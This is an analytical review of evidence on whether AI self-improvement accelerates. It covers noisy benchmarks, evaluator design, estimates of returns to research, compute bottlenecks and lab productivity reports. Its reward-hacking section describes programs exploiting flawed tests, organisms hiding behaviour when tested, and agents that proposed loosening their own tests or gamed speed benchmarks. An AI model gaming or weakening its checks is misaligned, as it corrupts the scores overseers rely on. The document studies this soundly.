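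Published comparisons often cannot reliably distinguish small improvements from chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the 500-task version of SWE-bench, and a 1-point gain about 36. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of leaderboard results within 2 points of each other. For six of the pairs, none of four statistical tests detected a difference between the two models.

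Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. If later improvements are smaller, they therefore take more testing to confirm, and the returns on further work can shrink even if new improvements are no harder to think of.

However, a search can work without certainty about every change. It can tolerate some mistakes as long as its choices help on average. Natural selection similarly works with advantages far too small to notice in any one animal, because useful variants are passed on slightly more often than harmful ones.

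### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose 16 agents are equally good and each solves half of the tasks it tries. If each tries 50 different tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 62% on average, so a search that keeps the top scorer will appear to gain about 12 points even though no agent has improved.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 questions outside the set. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

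The first rewrite often helped, because the original instructions were only one sentence long. After that, only 4 to 39% of the new versions were real improvements. When most changes do harm, a slightly higher score is weak evidence that a change helped. In a simple case with independent errors, the system should accept a change only if the measured gain is larger than:

−*μ* × *e*² / *s*²

Here *μ* is the average effect of a change, *s* is how much the effects vary, and *e* is the error in measuring them. If the average change lowers accuracy by 2 points, the effects vary by 2 points, and the error is 4 points, the measured gain should be more than 8 points. If a larger test cuts the error to 1 point, the measured gain only needs to be more than half a point.

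Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting changes did no better over whole runs than keeping any change that scored higher. One possible reason is that luck has usually inflated the current version's score on the same questions. The next version has to beat that score, which may keep out good changes as well as bad ones. Testing on more questions gave better final results on one task, sorting questions by type, but not on school mathematics.

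The simplest safeguard is to measure the total gain on unused questions. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 of them removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### Reward hacking

Even a test with no random error can measure the wrong thing. A program can then raise its score without achieving what the test's designers wanted, which is called reward hacking. This doesn't require any intention to cheat, because a search keeps whatever scores well, and a flaw in the test is often easier to find than a solution.

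*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many harmless examples. In one, researchers used GenProg to repair a sorting program, and their test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the scoring code measured how closely each program's output matched the right answers, which were stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the code then gave every program full marks.

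Simulations can have similar flaws. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly over land and measured their average speed for ten seconds. Some grew tall and fell over instead of walking. Robert Feldt evolved a system for stopping aircraft on a ship's deck, and it soon got nearly perfect scores by applying an enormous force. The number was too large for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero, and the landing looked gentle.

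People can fix such flaws once they notice them, but one fix is not always enough. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test and removed any that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop copying whenever they received the test's inputs. He then made those inputs look like the normal ones. The organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so many still passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment itself.

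A longer search has more chances to find a flaw in the test. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier research found that optimizing a system hard against a learned model of quality first raises its real quality and then lowers it. Agents that edit code can also weaken the test directly. During SIFT's development, a model sometimes proposed giving agents more time or more retries in the tests. Fu and colleagues blocked such changes by making the testing code off limits.

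Another possible defence is to choose among agents by hidden scores, as AIDE² did with its research agents, because an agent then gains little by exploiting quirks in the public scores. Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking by having the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, a kind of task that had played no part in the selection. The agents saw how fast each program ran in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the speed gain remained when they put the programs into the training code of three neural networks.

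The starting agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built one. The fall is encouraging, but it amounts to nine cases, and the final agent had only three fewer than the human-built one. The study also had no comparison run without hidden scores. Every coding prompt in the final agent includes a reminder that a hidden test will follow and an instruction to prefer robust solutions, which may explain some of the fall. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which changes caused the fall.

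### When a fixed test stops being useful

A test is saturated when the best candidates all get full marks, so it can no longer rank them. This happened when Iacob and colleagues evolved agents to write scientific papers and scored the papers with a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the test, although it had agreed with human decisions on only about 78% of a separate set of papers. The search could no longer use the reviewer's decisions to select better agents, even though the papers could still have been much better.

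In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge paper, Alex Iacob argues that the test used to score an agent sets an upper limit on how good the agent can become. This fits cases where a fixed reviewer answers only yes or no. It is too strong as a general rule, because some tests, such as timing a program or playing it against itself, have no maximum score that a program could reach.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluator during the search. Its name comes from a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her as an image for species that must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system works in stages:

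1. One evaluator scores all the agents for a whole stage and does not change during it.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that people had accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on those cases. The comparison uses a cautious estimate, which makes it harder to win through a few lucky answers.
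4. The system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different evaluators are not comparable.

The known answers are the main safeguard against agents and evaluators drifting together towards work that only the evaluator rates highly. As a second safeguard for papers, the researchers rewarded each new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, but it was 80% accurate on the human-written papers, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from an ordinary search.

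The clearest gain was in writing papers. On average, four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the new system's writer, compared with 21.8% of those by a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator and about the same budget. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the system's writer also did better with the other three. However, no human experts read the papers, and the average is a poor measure of their quality because one reviewer accepted 2% of the new writer's papers and another accepted 81%.

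The results in programming are less convincing because they come from only 28 held-out tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the new system's agent solved 23 of the 28 (82.1%) and the agent from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0%).

It is also unclear whether the changing evaluator caused even this difference. The search used ordinary software tests along with a series of AI code reviewers, and every reviewer except the last accepted nearly all the code it was given, whether or not the code worked. The search produced its best agent before the last reviewer was in use. Most of the accepted changes to the system's code affected parts that the programmer and reviewer shared, so changes meant to improve the reviewer may also have improved the programmer.

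Changing the evaluator can keep a search going after a fixed evaluator would have saturated, but the search still needs an outside standard. If the known answers are wrong or too easy, better evaluators will only learn to match them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the university describes the work as preliminary.

### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues arrange evaluators in order of reliability.

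| Evaluator | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Confirms that every step of a formal proof follows the rules | The theorem may not say what people meant |
| Running the program | Measures whether code passes tests or how fast it runs | A program can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| Judging model | Reads a piece of work and gives a verdict | It can make mistakes that a search learns to exploit |
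| Self-assessment | Uses a model's own confidence in its answer | It favours confident mistakes |

Their finding that self-improvement works best near the top of this list is a pattern in the papers they surveyed, not a measured law. Near the top, for example, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve ran programs to score them. At the bottom of the list, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside help. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their earlier answers. After a single outside check in the third round, they added more new information again.

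In computer-checked mathematics, a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a simple program checks each step. The model can make thousands of failed attempts, and the program will reject them all. The proofs that pass can be used as training data, and a second model can supply new theorems to try, so the process can run for a long time without a person checking each proof.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to score. Iacob and colleagues also evolved an agent that writes such proofs for olympiad problems, and three AI graders gave it an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had designed for these problems. But one of the graders had evolved alongside the agent, and its scores accounted for the agent's entire lead. Without them, the agent averaged 4.03 and the other system 4.08.

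Reliability probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the tasks with the most reliable evaluators also tend to have clear goals and fast tests, which could make improvement easier too. A reliable test can also be a poor guide for a search. A proof checker rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects nonsense, and the same problem made beginners' programming exercises so hard for genetic programming. Search still works well in mathematics partly because language models can often make progress on a proof without a score for every step.

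The more reliable evaluators also cover fewer kinds of work. Researchers cannot use a proof checker to decide whether a research question is worth asking, and current models have difficulty judging even whether a proposal is sound. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which twelve leading models consistently overrated the soundness of 1,099 research proposals.

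## Whether improvements compound or slow down

Testing determines how long each generation takes. Over many generations, the pace depends on whether better software speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. A simple model from growth economics reduces this question to one number, which researchers have tried to estimate from several kinds of software.

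### The growth model

Let *A* be the efficiency of some software, meaning how much useful work it does on a given amount of computing hardware. Let *R* be all the research that has gone into it so far. The model links them like this:

*A* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

The exponent *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Doubling the research therefore multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>, which is about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2 and about 1.6 if *r* is 0.7.

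The exponent *r* is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research, whoever does the research. A feedback loop forms when the software does the research itself, on a fixed set of computers. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes twice as much new work as the one before, but the software doing the work is 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as efficient. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2<sup>*r*</sup>, or 2<sup>1−*r*</sup>, times as long as the last. This is about 0.87 times as long if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long if *r* is 0.7.

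Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tenth doubling | 6.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Gain in efficiency after ten | 128-fold | 1,024-fold | 4,096-fold |

With an *r* of 0.7, progress slows down but doesn't stop, following a power law as the fitness of Lenski's bacteria did. With an *r* of 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so *r* has to fall below 1 eventually, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before it does.

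An *r* just above 1 would also be hard to notice. At 1.05, research would have to double 20 times, a millionfold increase, before a doubling took half as long as the first.

### Estimates of *r*

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that steady progress takes more and more researchers in many fields. In its best-known case, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

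This is compatible with a high *r*, even though it sounds like bad news for acceleration. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, which implies an *r* of roughly 5. People did the research, and better chips did not add more researchers, so chip progress did not take off on its own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bloom's group measured research by what companies spent on it, including equipment. A loop that runs on software alone adds only research labour, so its *r* should be lower than this estimate.

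Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated *r* for AI models as the ratio of two growth rates. The useful work that models do per unit of computing grew about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got a lower figure from computer chess, 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Most other estimates are higher. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI does all AI research, software progress could speed up without new hardware, and they put *r* between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill, also published central estimates above 1 that year. Tadepalli collected the results.

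| Source | Data | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running costs of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |

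Some of the ranges are 95% intervals, while Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals. Four of the six include values both above and below 1. The estimate for language models is the clearest exception and the most relevant, but it is probably also the most inflated, because the computing used to train these models grew enormously over the same years. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore have come from buying more chips.

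Part of the uncertainty comes from how efficiency is measured. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold fall, if it came entirely from software, would give an *r* of about 2.6 by Tadepalli's method. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. In Tadepalli's main source, the computing needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements. Averaging in estimates based on training lowered this to 2.5-fold.

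### How much acceleration the estimates imply

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if the higher estimates were right. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research, which gives an *r* of about 1.4. They assumed that AI does all the research, that nothing else slows progress, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each further doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

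In their model, *r* is the ratio of *λ* to *β*. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, while doubling the quality of the software makes further proportional gains harder by a factor of 2<sup>*β*</sup>. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers so often duplicate each other's work.

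In Tadepalli's model, *λ* can't be higher than 1. Setting it to 1 and leaving *β* unchanged would give an *r* of 0.99, and the acceleration would disappear. A proper recalculation would change both numbers, so 0.99 isn't a better estimate. But the tenfold speed-up clearly depends on a value of *λ* that probably includes the effect of growing computing power.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem pushes estimates of *r* up. They also give reasons why the true value could be higher. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, including better harnesses. On present evidence, it is easy to defend an *r* somewhat below or somewhat above 1.

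### The computing bottleneck

Researchers have to test most ideas about AI by training models, which takes hardware that a laboratory can't copy in seconds, as it can a program. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. Those researchers would all need the same limited set of machines for their experiments.

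How much this would slow them down depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, extra researchers help by designing better experiments and dropping bad ideas early. Otherwise, they wait their turn to run experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and a value of 0 means that it can't at all.

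Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing should be easy to substitute for researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, a shortage of computing wouldn't stop an acceleration, and the outcome would depend on *r*.

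But the companies may have bought more computing because their largest models kept growing, so each experiment at nearly full scale needed more of it. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the number of these experiments a company could run, rather than by its raw amount, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. On this estimate, extra researchers soon become useless without extra hardware. Progress could then accelerate only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

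The two estimates use the same 27 yearly observations, so they differ entirely because of how the model treats experiments. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training every year. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance, though the concern behind that estimate is still reasonable.

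People who expect acceleration answer that small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. How well small experiments predict large ones depends on the kind of improvement. In the search that produced the Lion optimizer, many of the optimizers that did best on small tasks failed on larger ones.

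Another answer is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that it reduces the compute needed for the largest training runs by the same proportion. If a laboratory uses the saving to train a more capable model, the number of near-full-scale experiments it can run stays the same. The answer works only where researchers can still learn something about future models from experiments on older ones.

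Some improvements avoid the problem because they need no training. AIDE²'s changes to a harness are an example, although the gains in that run also flattened out on a frozen model. Improving the model itself can be slow in calendar time too, since a large training run can take three months or more. A loop that had to train a new model from scratch in each generation would complete about four generations a year.

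No company has ever had millions of researchers and a fixed stock of chips, so data on past spending can't show what would happen if one did. A small-scale test, with many AI researchers sharing a fixed amount of computing for experiments, would give much better evidence than fitting another curve to data from the same four companies.

### Amdahl's law

Computing is one example of a part that doesn't speed up with the rest. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of faster hardware, gives the effect of any such part. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

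1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work done in 90 of them. Doing that work ten times as fast cuts the project to 19 days, making the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Doing it a hundred times as fast cuts the project to 10.9 days. Even if that work took no time, the other 10 days would remain, so the project cannot become more than ten times as fast.

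This has already happened on a small scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once AI was writing so much of the company's code.

The law also helps explain a dispute about how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain in productivity it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes this to mean about a 40-fold speed-up in labour, and guesses that a 5-fold one would be enough. Neither side used Amdahl's formula, but it shows how a fairly small disagreement about how much of the process AI can speed up leads to a very large one about the speed-up needed. A 40-fold speed-up doubles the pace if it applies to 51% of the process,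 and a 5-fold speed-up does so if it applies to 63%.

The share of the work that AI can't speed up may shrink over time, and this is the main way around the limit on overall speedup. Cutting that share from 10% to 4% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 25 times. Tadepalli built a model around this idea because the usual growth model treats researchers as interchangeable. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

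In Tadepalli's model, acceleration lasts only if software becomes more efficient fast enough (the condition that *r* exceeds 1) and AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks still done by humans limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. New abilities without efficiency gains don't help for long, because they spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

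To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The return on this side is 3.45, well above the 1 required for acceleration, even though Tadepalli attributed less than half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing.

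The model also gives a higher ceiling than Amdahl's law because it allows tasks to partly substitute for each other. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, the maximum speedup is 10 times under Amdahl's law and about 370 times under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can substitute for each other.

Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, which Tadepalli warns is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, and including it would presumably lower the 49%. METR's tasks have clear measures of success, so a model that does well on them may not be able to take over research of the same length.

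### What the laboratories report

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median person thought they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks both the eightfold and fourfold figures overstate the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

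The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. People still did most of the steering. Agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

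AI does best where a person has already set a goal and a way to measure it. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so this doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

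Agents have also done whole research projects of this kind. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of them study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

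Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, so the acceptance is better evidence that AI can complete a whole project than that it can do important research.

AI is less impressive at judging what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a wrong direction and had models suggest a next step. A judging model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that let the model decide would gain at some moments and lose at others, and it couldn't tell in advance when the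 model's choice would be better.

Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if that is right, choosing what to scale could be the slow part once AI does the rest.

### METR's measurement of the overall pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the output of research, rather than inputs such as code and working hours, using the combined benchmark scores of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

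Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on about 2, but said 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

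A doubling fits Amdahl's law reasonably well. If people really were four times as productive on two thirds of the work and no faster on the rest, the work as a whole would go twice as fast.

If METR is also right that AI caused most of the speed-up, this is second-order improvement at one of the world's leading laboratories, because the models helped speed up the process of improving models. But a single doubling can't show that the gains compound, because a good new tool would also raise the pace once and then leave it at the new level. The pace also jumped earlier, when agents did very little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best benchmark scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI links that jump to models trained to reason step by step and to more reinforcement learning, both of which people developed.

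METR's result also does not test the software-only loop in the growth model, where hardware stays fixed, because Anthropic and its competitors were adding chips throughout. The 2026 figures establish only that AI now speeds up research enough to matter, while people and new hardware still supply much of what the research needs.

### Forecasts

Anthropic's Jack Clark told Axios in June 2026 that AI progress would "speed up in coming years rather than stay the same, or diminish". Giansiracusa, a sceptic quoted by Scientific American, saw no reason to expect a decisive change and said, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't."

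OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It says it has already met an earlier goal, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon and get a similar date, mid-2028, for AI that can complete research projects of several months.

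The fastest forecast assumes that the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 6 November that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR has measured only one doubling, which can't confirm that the acceleration compounds.

A shortage of data could slow progress sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models have partly got round this by learning from their own attempts, using fast tests to identify which ones succeeded. Chan and colleagues say a key question is how widely this approach will work. They think it suits AI research, where agents can quickly test many changes, better than biology, where useful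 feedback may require slow and expensive experiments.

Anthropic also describes a future in which progress stalls, either because good research judgement doesn't come from more computing and data, or because chips and energy run short. It considers this unlikely, since every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. But a slowdown can take a long time to become visible. In the growth model, with an *r* of 0.95, research must double 20 times before a doubling takes twice as long as the first.
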